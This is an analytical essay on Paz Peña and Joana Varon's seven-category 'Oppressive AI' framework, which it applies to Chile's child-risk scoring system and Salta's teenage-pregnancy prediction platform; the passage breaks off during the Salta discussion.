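# The "Oppressive AI" framework of Paz Peña and Joana Varon

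## What notmy.ai is and how the framework was made

"Oppressive AI" is a set of seven categories for judging how a government's algorithmic system affects the people officials use it on. Paz Peña, from Chile, and Joana Varon, from Brazil, wrote it for notmy.ai, a project of the Brazilian organisation Coding Rights, and set it out most fully in the report *Not My AI* (2022). The categories are surveillance of the poor, embedded racism, patriarchal design, colonial extractivism, the automation of neoliberal policies, precarious labour and lack of transparency. Peña and Varon use them as a checklist.

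Peña and Varon both came to the subject from digital rights, the branch of human rights work that deals with privacy, surveillance and free expression online. Varon founded and directs Coding Rights, and in 2022 she was also a fellow at the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. Peña spent eight years as director of advocacy at Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation that works across Latin America. By 2022 she was an independent consultant and the secretary of Al Sur, a group of eleven organisations from seven countries. She had also helped create Acoso.Online, a website that advises people whose intimate images were published without their consent. She joined a council at Coding Rights in 2014, so her partnership with Varon predates notmy.ai by several years.

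The report came out of the Feminist Internet Research Network, which the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) leads. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) funds the network, according to APC (2022). APC also produced the volume in which Peña and Varon published their first essay on the subject, in 2019.

### The setting and the terms

When Varon and Peña surveyed Latin America in 2021, they found governments trying out algorithms in education, the courts, policing, public health and social benefits. Several projects were pilots or had only just started. US companies supported some of them. Varon and Peña think these companies treat the region as a laboratory for ideas they have not tested at home, and guess that the companies may fear criticism in the US.

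An algorithmic decision-making system is software that scores, sorts or selects people, or that advises an official who does. Peña and Varon include software that Chilean officials use to flag children, although the officials stress that a person makes the final decision about each child. They often call these systems simply "AI". *Decolonising AI*, their 2019 essay for GISWatch, defines AI broadly as technology that makes predictions by automatically detecting patterns in data. This definition covers ordinary statistical models fitted to administrative records, which are much closer than chatbots to the systems in their main cases.

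The term "digital welfare state" comes from Philip Alston, who reported to the General Assembly in 2019 as UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights. It means a state that runs social protection through data and automated tools. Alston warned that governments use these tools to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". He did not object to technology in welfare as such. Varon and Peña (2021) report in *Artificial intelligence and consent* that he wanted governments to stop obsessing about fraud and savings and to ask first how technology could raise the living standards of the worst off.

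Varon and Peña adapt the term to their region. They argue that most Latin American countries never had a welfare state to digitise. The software there automates targeting, the practice of giving a benefit only to people whom the state has selected as poor or at risk, instead of to everyone as a right. In a country with long-standing entitlements, critics can say that automation is eroding them. Varon and Peña say instead that the new systems entrench an arrangement in which the poor were already applicants for a service rather than holders of a right.

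Intersectionality is the view that gender, race, class, sexuality and territory act together in producing disadvantage, so nobody can properly understand one of them in isolation. The state deals with a teenage girl from a migrant family in a poor district as all of these things at once, and a database that records her age, address and country of origin combines them in a single row. Peña and Varon look for harm to gender equality "and all its intersectionalities", which determines the systems they study and explains why a feminist framework has categories on race, poverty and mining. For the same reason, they call their approach "transfeminist", a word they take from the philosopher Sayak Valencia, who uses it against kinds of feminism that have helped to justify excluding people on grounds of gender, migration, race or class.

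### How the authors built the map and the categories

Varon and Peña began by asking why Latin American governments were adopting these systems in public services, and what the systems meant for gender equality, cultural diversity, and sexual and reproductive rights. They also asked what feminist theory could offer people who wanted to correct the imbalance of power that such systems enforce.

Peña and Varon found cases through desk research and a questionnaire sent to digital rights networks in Latin America. By April 2021 they had mapped 24 projects in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay, and they left a form open on the notmy.ai site so that others could add to the map. They chose two of the mapped systems for close study, both in the area where education and social benefits overlap. One was Chile's Sistema Alerta Niñez. The other was the platform that Salta province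 in Argentina built with Microsoft, which a Brazilian ministry later tried out.

Peña and Varon also filed public information requests for Chile and Brazil. The report's annexes list ten Chilean documents, including the developers' final report, a manual and the guidelines for the pilot. For Brazil, they list four sets of requests and answers and the ministry's agreement with Microsoft. There is no annex for Argentina. The account of Salta relies on press reports, politicians' public statements and a technical critique by a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, so it draws less on the government's own papers than the other two accounts do. Peña and Varon report no interviews with families or caseworkers in any of the three countries. Their evidence is mostly about how officials and developers designed, justified and described the systems, and much less about what happened to particular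 children afterwards.

Peña and Varon collected projects "with likely harmful implications on gender equality", and they say they never meant to produce a full record of public-sector AI in the region. Such a record would be hard to make, since governments disclose little and often announce projects in the press that are then difficult to trace. The map's 24 projects cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because the map leaves out projects that seemed harmless and there is no count of all the systems in use. They also judged the likely harm from a system's design and purpose, often at the pilot stage. The map does show that governments in the region were already using such systems, and in which areas, and Peña and Varon claim no more for it.

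Projects were included in the map only if they were likely to cause harm, so likely harm was not a finding of the research. APC's publicity for the report was less careful about this. In a March 2022 statement, APC wrote that the research had found likely harmful implications "in 24 of the projects mapped", which a reader could easily take to mean 24 out of some larger number.

The categories have a similar problem. Varon and Peña say they drew them partly from a review of published criticism and partly from their two case studies. They then apply the categories to the same two cases and call this a test, so a good fit was to be expected. The cases are useful for showing what each category means in practice, but a proper test would need a system they hadn't used to draft the categories. They call the framework a work in progress and invite readers to reshape it for other contexts. They also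 acknowledge that much of the criticism they reviewed concerns the United States, where more of these projects have got past the pilot phase, and they offer the Latin American cases as a corrective.

### From the 2019 essay to the 2022 report

*Decolonising AI*, the first text, appeared in 2019 in *Global Information Society Watch* (GISWatch), APC's volume that year on AI and human rights. Rising Voices, an initiative of the citizen media network Global Voices, republished it in January 2020. The essay begins with the Salta platform, then describes three features that Peña and Varon found in several Latin American systems. First, states use poor people's data to impose an identity on them and leave them no room to renegotiate it. Second, neither specialists nor the communities concerned take part in the design, and nobody answers for the results. Third, governments obtain the systems from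 companies or universities in what Peña and Varon call "neoliberal consortiums". These features and the essay's remarks on race and colonialism cover most of the later framework, but the essay does not list seven categories or discuss the low-paid workers who label data and the mining of minerals for electronics.

The August 2021 edition of Varon and Peña's report, *Not My A.I.*, contains all seven categories, the map and both case studies. In December 2021 they published their article on consent in *Internet Policy Review*. It draws on the same cases but discusses what agreement to data collection is worth when a benefit depends on it, and does not set out the seven categories. In October 2022 the Carr Center issued a discussion paper, also titled *Not My A.I.* (Varon and Peña, 2022), which summarises findings from the project. In it, they accept human rights as a goal but do not rest their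 case on rights alone, objecting that "rights are not universally accessed" and that a universal framework can lose sight of who holds power now.

The second edition of the report came out in December 2022. Most of the changes are copy-editing, with footnotes replacing the in-text references and smoother English. Peña and Varon also reworded a passage on whether Chilean families can be said to consent to the use of their data. They kept the same categories, annexes and count of 24 projects.

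One change near the end is substantive. In 2021 Varon and Peña wrote that where a system neither exposes the powerful nor targets its own developers or their group, the developers "are also not the ones to check" whether it is oppressive. In 2022 they replaced this rule about who may judge with a presumption that a system is probably oppressive if it does not expose the powerful and the people who will use it had no part in developing it. The new version is easier to apply, since an outsider can find out who took part in a design. But it is also looser, because the users may not be the people affected. The users of a child-protection score, for example, are caseworkers, not the families it ranks, so under a literal reading a ministry could escape the presumption by consulting its own staff. Varon and Peña can hardly intend this, because they object throughout the report that the affected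 communities had no say.

### Who has used the framework since

Derechos Digitales, where Peña used to work, took up Peña and Varon's questions in a practical guide, Juliana Guerra's *Towards a feminist framework for AI development*. Guerra quotes their demand to ask "why to build it?" before asking how, and lists their categories among the feminist frameworks she reviewed. She also interviewed seven women who work in AI or data science in Latin America. She writes for organisations and communities that may want to build something themselves, whereas Peña and Varon write about people who were never consulted. One step of her guide is to decide whether an AI system is the best way to meet a need the group has identified. Guerra sets Peña and Varon's questions beside the work of Patricio Velasco and Jamila Venturini, who compared four public-sector systems in the region and found that governments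 had little provision for assessing whether a proposed tool was needed.

Varon and Peña designed the framework's seven categories for welfare offices, but Coding Rights has also used the framework beyond government. Its policy brief *Federated AI Commons ecosystem* reproduces the diagram of the categories as a way to assess harms that come in several layers. The examples around the diagram include deepfake nude generators, biased image generators and the Israeli military's use of AI to select bombing targets.

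In an article translated into Turkish as *Feminist Yapay Zekâyı Şekillendirmek* (Toupin, 2025), the communication scholar Sophie Toupin sorts feminist AI into six types, according to whether people pursue it as a model, a design, a policy, a culture, a discourse or a science. Peña and Varon's "transfeminist AI" is among the definitions she considered. She argues that feminist technologists, activists and artists have developed a critical approach but have not yet got beyond a liberal programme of including more people in technology. Toupin does not single out Peña and Varon, and the criticism fits them poorly, since they wrote in 2019 that diversity and inclusivity "are not enough".

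Anna Antonakis of Bern University of Applied Sciences uses the framework more directly. Her undated conference abstract, *Can AI Be Feminist?*, applies three of the categories (precarious labour, patriarchal design and lack of transparency) to the AI industry at large, from data labelling to the make-up of technology leadership. She values the framework because it connects the material and discursive sides of power and identifies concrete areas of harm. Like the policy brief, her abstract uses the categories outside the public sector. None of these four works applies all seven categories to another government system, a test the original cases could not provide.

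Coding Rights' *Why Is Artificial Intelligence a Feminist Issue?*, a page that was online in August 2026, describes Not My A.I. as ongoing, with Varon and Peña in charge and the map open to new entries. The page is undated, and the December 2022 report still gave the count from April 2021, so "ongoing" is weak evidence of recent work. Varon has since turned to imagining other kinds of technology. With Lucía Egaña Rojas, she wrote *Compost engineers and sus saberes lentos* (2024), a manifesto for "regenerative technologies", on a grant from the Feminist AI Research Network, which IDRC also supports.

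## The seven categories, one by one

Most of the research behind the categories was published between 2016 and 2021. In *Not My AI*, Peña and Varon explain each category in a page or less and end the report with six questions to ask about any system. One question covers both racism and sexism, and another covers both labour and extraction. The question of whether the developers belong to the group the system targets matches no category.

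### Surveillance of the poor

Governments have long watched poor people more closely than others. Peña and Varon argue that software continues this practice by turning poverty into machine-readable data. Their main source is Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), a study of welfare technology in the United States. Eubanks places these tools in a long line of institutions that tried to contain, monitor and punish the poor.

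One of Eubanks's examples is a model that helps officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls about child welfare. The county's databases record a family's use of public services but not the parenting help it pays for privately. Eubanks argues that the model will therefore give poor and working-class families higher risk scores and bring them more scrutiny. The county published a point-by-point rebuttal of her account.

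In *What is data justice?* (2017), Linnet Taylor describes how detailed data lets authorities infer people's movements, activities and behaviour. Peña and Varon think this matters most for people on low incomes, about whom governments used to have poor statistics. They also cite Cathy O'Neil's observation in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that wealthy people increasingly deal with a person while machines process the poor.

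The category belongs in a feminist framework because many of the people being watched are women. Peña and Varon repeat a claim from the UN's 1995 women's conference in Beijing that 70% of the world's poor were women. The figure was old by 2022, and they don't explain how it was calculated. Their argument doesn't depend on it, since benefit programmes often deal with a household through the mother. Castro and López studied one such programme, Colombia's Familias en Acción, in *Vigilando a las "buenas madres"* ("Watching the 'good mothers'", 2021).

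The question for an assessor is whether the system is based on surveilling the poor.

### Embedded racism

In a 2020 report, E. Tendayi Achiume, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on racism, wrote that digital technologies can create and maintain racial exclusion in systemic or structural ways. Peña and Varon start from this report, then turn to Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019). Benjamin argues that new tools reproduce old racial injustices while their makers promote them as more objective than what came before. When such tools measure how much people deserve an opportunity, she says, their designers are building a digital caste system.

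The best-known measurement available to Peña and Varon was *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces by gender. The programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. According to Peña and Varon, Buolamwini and Gebru blamed training data made up overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned, male-looking faces. The error rates are for products of that time and don't show how current ones perform.

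Benjamin describes a different fault from the unequal error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru measured. Developers can, at least in principle, fix those error rates with better data. But a model might predict arrests quite accurately in a city that over-polices its Black districts, and police who acted on its predictions would send even more officers there. Benjamin's criticism would apply in full to that model. Her criticism is also more useful than theirs for welfare systems, most of which use forms and records instead of faces. Race enters these systems through columns such as ethnicity, neighbourhood and country of origin.

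Peña and Varon ask whether a system is likely to reproduce structural inequalities of race, gender and sexuality.

### Patriarchal by design

Peña and Varon use this category for sexism, the assumption that everyone is heterosexual, and the sorting of people into two genders. Their most relevant evidence about public services comes from Varon's 2021 research with Mariah Rafaela Silva on facial recognition in Brazil, where government bodies used it to check people's identity before giving them access to services. Silva and Varon found little published information about accuracy, and none that broke down errors by demographic group. Audits elsewhere had shown that facial recognition programs fail more often on some groups, but the government was not tracking whom it denied access.

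Díaz Hernández describes a harsher case in Venezuela, where the state used biometric systems to control who could buy basic necessities. Foreigners and transgender people complained of discrimination. Venezuelan law did not recognize trans people's identities, and the biometric systems enforced this existing exclusion when they tried to shop.

In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021), Tomasev and colleagues at DeepMind argued that work on algorithmic fairness had left out sexual orientation and gender identity. Part of the difficulty is that an auditor can compare error rates only between groups that the data distinguishes, and few registries record who is gay. Recording this would make the audit possible, but it would also give the state a list of its gay citizens. A remedy for this category could therefore make surveillance worse, and the framework has no rule for choosing which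 harm to reduce.

West, Whittaker and Crawford argued in *Discriminating Systems* (2019) that the lack of diversity in the AI industry and the bias in its products are a single problem. Of the report's claims, this one most closely supports asking whether developers belong to the group their system targets.

### Colonial extractivism of data bodies and territories

Data extractivism means taking people's data as a free raw material, by analogy with mining in colonised territories. Peña and Varon take the idea from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's *Data Colonialism* (2019) and Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). On this account, two beliefs make the taking look natural. People believe that personal data is simply there to be used, and that only corporations can process it, so it is reasonable for them to own the result.

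The analogy with mining is imperfect because copying a record leaves the original in place. People lose control over later uses of the record, and any share in what others earn from it. Mohamed, Png and Isaac describe the harms more precisely in *Decolonial AI* (2020). They use "algorithmic exploitation" for cases where institutions profit from people who are already marginalised, "algorithmic dispossession" for the concentration of power in a few hands, and "algorithmic oppression" for the subordination of one social group to the privilege of another.

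The "territories" in the heading are physical places. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford describes AI as an extractive industry that consumes minerals, energy, cheap labour and data. Latin America supplies some of the minerals. Peña and Varon point to the lithium deposits shared by Argentina, Bolivia and Chile, and to the tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold of the Amazon. In earlier work, Varon and Camila Nobrega wrote about how Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses minerals from parts of the Amazon where there is a land conflict with indigenous people.

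Data and minerals are awkward to combine in one checklist item, because a ministry could get real consent for every record it used and still run the software on servers made with minerals from disputed land. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) treat the two separately, proposing environmental impact and consent as additions to the seven principles for data science they set out in 2020.

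### Automation of neoliberal policies

Peña and Varon use "neoliberal policy" to mean cutting and targeting public spending, bringing in private providers and treating poverty as an individual problem. They argue that welfare software often carries out this policy while being presented as innovation. They take a list of signs of this from Alston's 2019 report, including smaller welfare budgets, fewer beneficiaries and intrusive conditions on the remaining help. They also cite Payal Arora's *The Bottom of the Data Pyramid* (2016), which attributes the good reputation of such projects to a belief that companies can profit from poor people's data and that the poor will only gain from it.

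Latin American governments were targeting social spending, or aiming it at selected groups, long before they used software to do so. Peña and Varon describe two waves of neoliberal reform, the first after the military coups of the 1970s and the second after the debt crisis. In the second, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank pressed governments to privatise and decentralise services and to target social spending.

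An invented example shows how a right can become a queue. Suppose that 10,000 children in a city could use a support programme. If support is a universal right, officials need only establish that a child lives there, and any shortage of places is the government's failure. But if the government funds only 2,000 places, somebody has to choose among the children. That requires a criterion, such as poverty or risk, and data on every family. A model turns the data into scores, and the programme admits the 2,000 children who rank highest. Chilean authorities themselves spoke of "ordering the queue". The mother of the child ranked 2,001st can no longer say that the state is withholding something it owes her, and can only dispute the score.

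Several steps in this chain are political. Someone decided to fund 2,000 places, to choose by risk rather than by lottery, and to count some things as risk and leave out others. Peña and Varon write that automation gives "the degree of technological resolutions to ideological decisions". The list an official receives already reflects those decisions, and the remaining debate is about accuracy. A more accurate model would change which 2,000 children got a place, but 8,000 would still go without.

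Automated systems can also define who counts as poor as they include some people and exclude others. Peña and Varon cite López's *Experimentando con la pobreza* (2020), on the Colombian registry SISBÉN, for this point.

A defender of targeting would reply that caseworkers ranked families long before they had models, and that a limited budget does more good if the poorest come first. Peña and Varon do not address this argument. They rely on critics such as the Brazilian scholar Sônia Draibe, who argued in 1994 that targeting stigmatises the people it serves and divides citizens between "a policy for the poor (in general a poor policy)" and a better one for the rich. Her objection applies equally to a paper waiting list, so it cannot by itself show that automation makes things worse. To show that, Peña and Varon also need their point about political choices that look technical.

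Targeting, which means choosing who is served, is easy to confuse with surveillance because a state that wants to select the poor usually begins by collecting data on them. In the example, the surveillance covered all 10,000 families the state examined, while the targeting selected the 2,000 it helped. A state could also record everybody's purchases while giving everybody the same ration, or it could target a benefit using a one-page declaration of income that it later destroys.

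### Precarious labour

*Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, describes the people who label images and clean databases so that software appears to work by itself. Peña and Varon describe this work as underpaid and insecure, with long hours and no social benefits, while the engineers who build the systems enjoy very different conditions. They ask "Who takes care of your database?" and compare data work with care work, which people also rely on but rarely value.

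In *Fostering a Federated AI Commons ecosystem*, Varon, Costanza-Chock and Gebru later cited the more specific case of workers in Kenya who earned less than two dollars an hour training filters for toxic text and images, and who were traumatised by the work.

All of this concerns large technology companies and fits a ministry's risk score less well. Peña and Varon ask whether the system is based on precarious labour, but a model trained on administrative records may need no image labellers. Caseworkers recorded what had happened to earlier families, and clerks typed in much of the rest. Their work may be precarious too, but an assessor would have to find that out from the ministry's own contracts.

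### Lack of transparency

Peña and Varon begin with two institutions that want transparency for different reasons. The AI Now Institute warned in 2018 that government agencies could threaten civil liberties if they adopted algorithmic tools without transparency, accountability and outside oversight. In a 2019 OECD working paper, Berryhill and colleagues valued transparency as a way to build public trust. This second aim is much weaker, because an agency could pursue trust by publishing only what reflects well on it.

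In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that the ideal of transparency leaves the work of checking to individuals, who have neither the time nor the wish to do it. Peña and Varon add Brevini and Pasquale's (2020) suggestion that independent government intermediaries with the right expertise take on part of this work. Ananny and Crawford also objected that people focus on opening up the algorithm, although a system consists of people and institutions as well as code. Peña and Varon agree, and want the values, people, places and processes behind a system made public too. For a welfare score, this would include the contract, the reasons for commissioning the score and the instructions to staff.

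Peña and Varon ask whether the wider community can see enough of a system to check the answers to all the other questions for itself. Secrecy is a fault in its own right, and it also prevents outsiders from judging the system on the other categories.

### Paternalism and consultation

Two complaints recur in Peña and Varon's case studies but are not among the report's seven categories. One is paternalism, which means acting on people for their supposed good without treating them as able to decide for themselves. The other is that nobody consulted the people affected. APC mentions neither in its summary, which has one finding for each category.

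Paternalism comes up mostly in discussing neoliberal policy. Peña and Varon criticise an approach to "vulnerable childhood" that treats poverty as a family's own problem and presents caseworkers as protectors of people at risk. Drawing on Schöngut-Grollmus's 2017 research on a Chilean children's programme, they say the state treats a child as an object to protect from the adult world and overlooks the child's capacity to affect society. A state with a generous universal budget could treat children the same way, so paternalism does not depend on targeting. Paternalism is also relevant to patriarchal design when officials decide for girls what should happen to their bodies, as critics said of the Salta platform.

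The lack of consultation relates to several categories. Peña and Varon treat it as part of technocratic, neoliberal policymaking in the Chilean case and raise it together with accountability in the Brazilian case. It is also related to extractivism, because they judge consent to data collection by the standard of free, prior and informed consent, familiar from mining on indigenous land. But consent is one person's agreement to the use of her own records, whereas consultation gives a group a say in whether the system should exist and what it should do.

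Transparency also cannot replace consultation. A ministry could publish its code, contract and error rates on the day a system starts, and the affected families would still have had no say in it. Velasco and Venturini, whose comparison Guerra cites, found that governments made even less provision for learning what affected people wanted from a tool's design than for checking whether anyone needed the tool.

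Peña and Varon leave the list open, so anyone who thinks consultation deserves a category may add one. In the 2021 edition, *Not My A.I*, they already asked whether seven were enough. Coding Rights (2022) later renamed the second category "structural racism integrated in the algorithm" in a submission to the jurists drafting an AI bill for Brazil's Senate.

### An invented example: automatic enrolment in a cash benefit

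The two systems that Peña and Varon studied are meant to predict trouble in people's lives. The categories are harder to apply to a system that simply pays people. For example, a hypothetical registry could match birth, wage and school records every month to find every family with children whose income is below a legal limit. It would then start paying a cash benefit into the mother's account without anyone having to apply.

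The registry records families' poverty as machine-readable data. Whether this amounts to surveillance of the poor depends on who else may use the records. If the law limits their use to payments, the state learns little new. If fraud investigators or child-protection officers can search them, enrolment exposes a family to scrutiny it never asked for.

The benefit only partly fits the neoliberal policy category. It is targeted, since richer families get nothing, and Peña and Varon object to targeting as such. But by Alston's signs it doesn't fit, because the number of beneficiaries rises, intrusive interviews disappear and payment follows from a legal right. This could change without much new software. If a later government capped the budget and told officials to pay the poorest families first, they could use the same database to put families in a queue.

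An assessor couldn't judge racism from the design alone. The registry identifies only families that appear in the records, so it may miss recent migrants, or indigenous families whose births went unregistered and whose wages are informal. The assessor would need to know how many eligible families it leaves out, and from which groups. It is also unclear whether the design is patriarchal. Paying the mother may give her some independence, but it also builds into the software the assumption that women raise children, and the software has no obvious way to handle two fathers or a trans parent whose documents don't match their identity.

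Transparency matters here because a family that the registry overlooks, unlike one that applies and is rejected, receives no refusal to appeal against and may never learn that it was eligible. The ministry would have to publish the rule and let people look up their own status. As for paternalism, the state enrols families without asking them, though they can decide how to spend the cash. The design does not provide for consultation.

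Labour and minerals, by contrast, concern almost any computer system. The registry's servers contain mined metals, but so do those of a hospital or of Coding Rights itself, so this doesn't help us judge whether automatic enrolment is a good idea. The data half of extractivism is more specific to the registry, since it depends on whether parents agreed to this use of their records and whether a contractor keeps a copy. Surveillance and neoliberal policy relate most closely to the system's purpose, while racism and patriarchal design concern how it sorts people and whom it fails.

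A ministry can still consider labour and minerals when choosing between two versions of the same system. Varon and colleagues recommend small models built for one task, cooperatives that pay data workers properly, and attention to the ecological footprint. By these standards, a simple matching program on existing servers would do better than a large model rented from a technology company, and it would probably handle the families' payments just as well.

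## The categories applied in Chile, Argentina and Brazil

Peña and Varon applied their categories to the two systems they studied closely. The first, Chile's Sistema Alerta Niñez (SAN), scores children by their risk of having their rights violated. The second is a platform that officials in Salta, Argentina, wanted to use to identify girls likely to become pregnant or leave school. Projeto Horus was its Brazilian version.

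### How SAN works

President Sebastián Piñera announced a "Childhood Alert" system on his first day in office, 11 March 2018. Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand and Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez designed its predictive model for the Ministry of Social Development and Family. In *The Child Alert System*, Valderrama (2021) reconstructed the model's development from tender papers, information requests and the developers' final report. He had indirect ties to the framework, since he wrote the study for Derechos Digitales, Peña's former employer, with support from the Canadian body that also funds the network behind *Not My AI*. But his figures on the model come from the developers.

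In May 2018 María Paz Hermosilla, the director of Adolfo Ibáñez University's public innovation laboratory, GobLab, invited Rhema Vaithianathan of the Auckland university to meet ministry staff. Vaithianathan had led work on the Allegheny County model and on an earlier one that New Zealand never put into use. In September the ministry opened its tender, and the two universities held a seminar with senior ministry officials. In October they won the contract as the only bidder, for 159 million pesos (about US$231,000). The evaluation gave 60% of its weight to the bidder's experience and had no criterion for ethics. Valderrama thought the process looked tailored to this bidder. The dates fit his reading but don't prove it, since a ministry that wanted this kind of model would have had few experienced teams to choose from.

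The developers used records of about 3.9 million children who were under 16 on 30 June 2016, and looked at what happened to them over the next two years. The tool was meant to help prevent violations of children's rights in general, but the developers had no direct measure of these violations. They instead used contact with SENAME, the national service for minors, which ran both child protection and juvenile justice programmes. Their models were best at predicting one kind of contact, the state's removal of a child from the family, so most of their analysis is about that.

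The developers assembled 280 variables for each child. Of these, 75 came from SENAME, 57 from school records, 39 from a public programme for pregnancy and early childhood, 32 from the registry of households and 16 from the civil registry. The other 61 described crime and social conditions near the child's home. The developers fitted the models on data from two thirds of the children and tested them on the rest. They chose LASSO regression, a method that shrinks the weight of uninformative variables to zero, because it was simple and performed about as well as the alternatives.

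On the test data, the LASSO models had an AUC of roughly 0.88 to 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child whom the state later separated from the family than to a randomly chosen child whom it did not. Guessing would give 0.5. The developers also found that, with the single model covering all ages, the 5% of children with the highest scores accounted for between 68.5% and 77.5% of later separations, depending on the age group.

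These are good results, but Valderrama points out that the developers gave no false-positive rate. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the state separates 500 of every 100,000 children from their families within two years. A model that flags the top 5% will flag 5,000 children. If it identifies three quarters of the children who are later separated, 375 of the flagged children will be separated and 4,625 will not. Some of the families who stay together may still want help, but a caseworker who treats a high score as a prediction of separation will usually be wrong.

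The model may also do worse on the children it is meant for. The local childhood offices that use SAN exclude children who are already in SENAME's programmes or before the courts. Yet a family's history with SENAME was one of the best predictors, and without it the single model identified only 40% to 63% of separations. The published accuracy is therefore probably due in part to children whom the offices exclude.

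The models were also better at identifying at-risk children among the poor than among the rich. The developers explained that poorer families have more contact with public services and so leave more records. They acknowledged that the models could overestimate the risk for these families, but thought this less worrying than in criminal justice, because a high score leads only to an offer of help. The skew was hard to measure because only half of the youngest children had a known socioeconomic classification.

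Valderrama adds that burglaries, unemployment and single-parent homes in a neighbourhood could raise the scores of the children who live there. Higher scores would lead to more visits, and caseworkers would record more alerts, making the area look even riskier. However, he reports that the model did not yet use alerts recorded by local staff, so this feedback loop was a risk for later versions.

In the offices, a coordinator receives a list of children ranked by score and divides the cases among managers, who must each take at least 40 at a time. A manager tries three times within ten working days to reach the family. If the family refuses, the office moves to the next case on the list. If the family accepts, the manager visits the home, does a standard assessment and draws up a plan of up to four months, which the family must approve.

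The government says that the score is one input among several and that people make the decisions. In November 2020 officials told Valderrama that the predictive tool had identified 56.8% of the children then receiving support, alerts from the early childhood programme 32%, and local staff 11.2%. He takes these figures as confirmation that the tool is just another input. They also show that it found more children than the other sources combined. A manager can overrule the ranking, but can only make decisions about families the office knows of, and in most cases the offices learned of the family from the score.

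### Peña's criticisms

Peña, who also published the Chilean analysis under her name alone, begins with how officials described SAN. Alejandra Candia, the undersecretary for social evaluation, called it an "innovative preventive targeting instrument". Chile had been targeting social spending for more than 40 years, so in Peña's view the new technology made an old policy look revolutionary. She also objects to an official who spoke of forecasting the first "symptoms" of school dropout, drug use or crime. This language presents social problems as a disease in the child and the family, which is part of the paternalism she and Varon criticize. However, press statements are better evidence of how officials thought than of how caseworkers behaved, and families had at least some say because they had to approve their plan.

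They had none in the design. The developers interviewed five Chilean experts and three people from abroad, two of whom worked at Vaithianathan's research centre. They advised the ministry to hold a second, better-informed conversation once it had settled the pilot's design, but Valderrama found no evidence that the ministry did so.

Peña's most original criticism concerns "service acceptability", the developers' term for whether families will take up what the state offers. In *Not My AI*, she and Varon argue that the developers used the idea to avoid accountability. The developers advised staff to approach families with a "positive formulation" instead of stressing their risk factors. They also recommended piloting the tool with newborns, when families are in great need and open to extra support. Peña and Varon take this to mean that the ministry should look for people too needy to ask questions.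 A kinder explanation is that a voluntary service fails if nobody wants it, and new parents often do want help. But a family that accepts help without knowing about the score has not agreed to be scored.

Peña and Varon are less fair to the developers when they suggest that the recommendations were mainly about communication. According to Valderrama, the developers also recommended an ethics review, an impact evaluation, a way for families to opt out, and a public document explaining whether families could see and correct their data. He found no such document published by the ministry, so on this point the criticism applies more to the ministry than to the universities.

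The developers also wrote of a "social license", meaning that society accepts a use of personal data as legitimate. They thought this was easier to obtain in Chile because citizens were used to the state processing their data to allocate benefits. Peña and Varon note that the United Nations popularised the term in 2004 to encourage companies, mainly in extractive industries, to involve indigenous peoples in their projects and obtain their consent. They doubt that SAN had proper consent. Their objection is sound even without the comparison to extractive industries, because people who let the state record their income to qualify for a benefit have not agreed to a forecast about their children. Valderrama adds that SAN could draw on records of families who had never joined the household registry.

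On race, the developers compared Chile with other countries and wrote that "we do not see similar concerns". But in January 2019 Chilean children's rights groups had published an open letter warning that the system could stigmatise indigenous people, migrants and people on low incomes. Valderrama describes only one comparison in the developers' report of how the model treats different groups, and it is by socioeconomic level. This leaves open whether the model treats indigenous and migrant children worse.

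### The audit and SAN since 2021

A few months into the pilot, officials decided to have the data and the model checked for bias, and the Inter-American Development Bank paid the Spanish consultancy Eticas to do it. The Chilean government refused to give Peña and Varon the results, which still appear to be unpublished. The bank has published *Robô Laura*, an audit in which Eticas examined whether a Brazilian system that warns of deterioration in patients was desirable as well as fair. A similar audit of SAN would be directly relevant to what Peña and Varon most want to know.

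SAN's pilot covered twelve municipalities. Chile has since passed a law on children's rights that makes the local offices permanent. According to the Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Informe Tercer Trimestre 2025* (2026), all 345 communes must have an office. Under the ministry's *Regula aspectos técnicos y de funcionamiento del Sistema de Información de Protección* (2026), a resolution in the official gazette, these offices use a "targeting instrument" to detect risks to children. They may process a child's data for this purpose before the child enters the office.

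The resolution does not name SAN or describe a model. But it refers to a "targeting instrument", the term the ministry used for SAN in the 2018 tender, and the purpose is the same. SAN or a successor is therefore probably in use, though the ministry may have changed the method.

Secrecy about such systems is still a problem in Chile. In September 2025 the country's Transparency Council reviewed automated systems that help officials decide on subsidies, benefits and services and found gaps in the information available about them, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026). As a remedy, GobLab, one of SAN's developers, designed a transparency sheet for public algorithms and a tool for measuring bias. Chile's science and finance ministries jointly launched both, according to the finance ministry's *Ministerios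 de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable*.

### Salta's pregnancy predictions

SAN's developers reviewed seven international cases, including the pregnancy tool used in Salta, Argentina. Its official name was Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social, and the provincial Ministry of Early Childhood ran it with Microsoft. Peña and Varon date the pilot to 2015. They also cite a Salta government press release of May 2016 about the platform's use in another province, Tierra del Fuego, so some version existed by then. The pregnancy model could be more recent, since officials may have collected data for some time before anyone fitted a model to it.

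The database covered 12,000 girls and women aged 10 to 19 in a poor area. It recorded their age, neighbourhood, ethnicity, country of origin and disabilities. It also recorded the education of the head of the household, the number of people in the home and whether the home had hot water. In 2018 the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said that with a name and address the government could tell five or six years ahead which girl was "86% predestined to have a teenage pregnancy".

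The number may have been the model's overall accuracy, though it sounds like one girl's probability of becoming pregnant. If 10 in every 100 girls become pregnant as teenagers, a program that predicted "no" for every girl would be right 90% of the time but would identify none of those 10.

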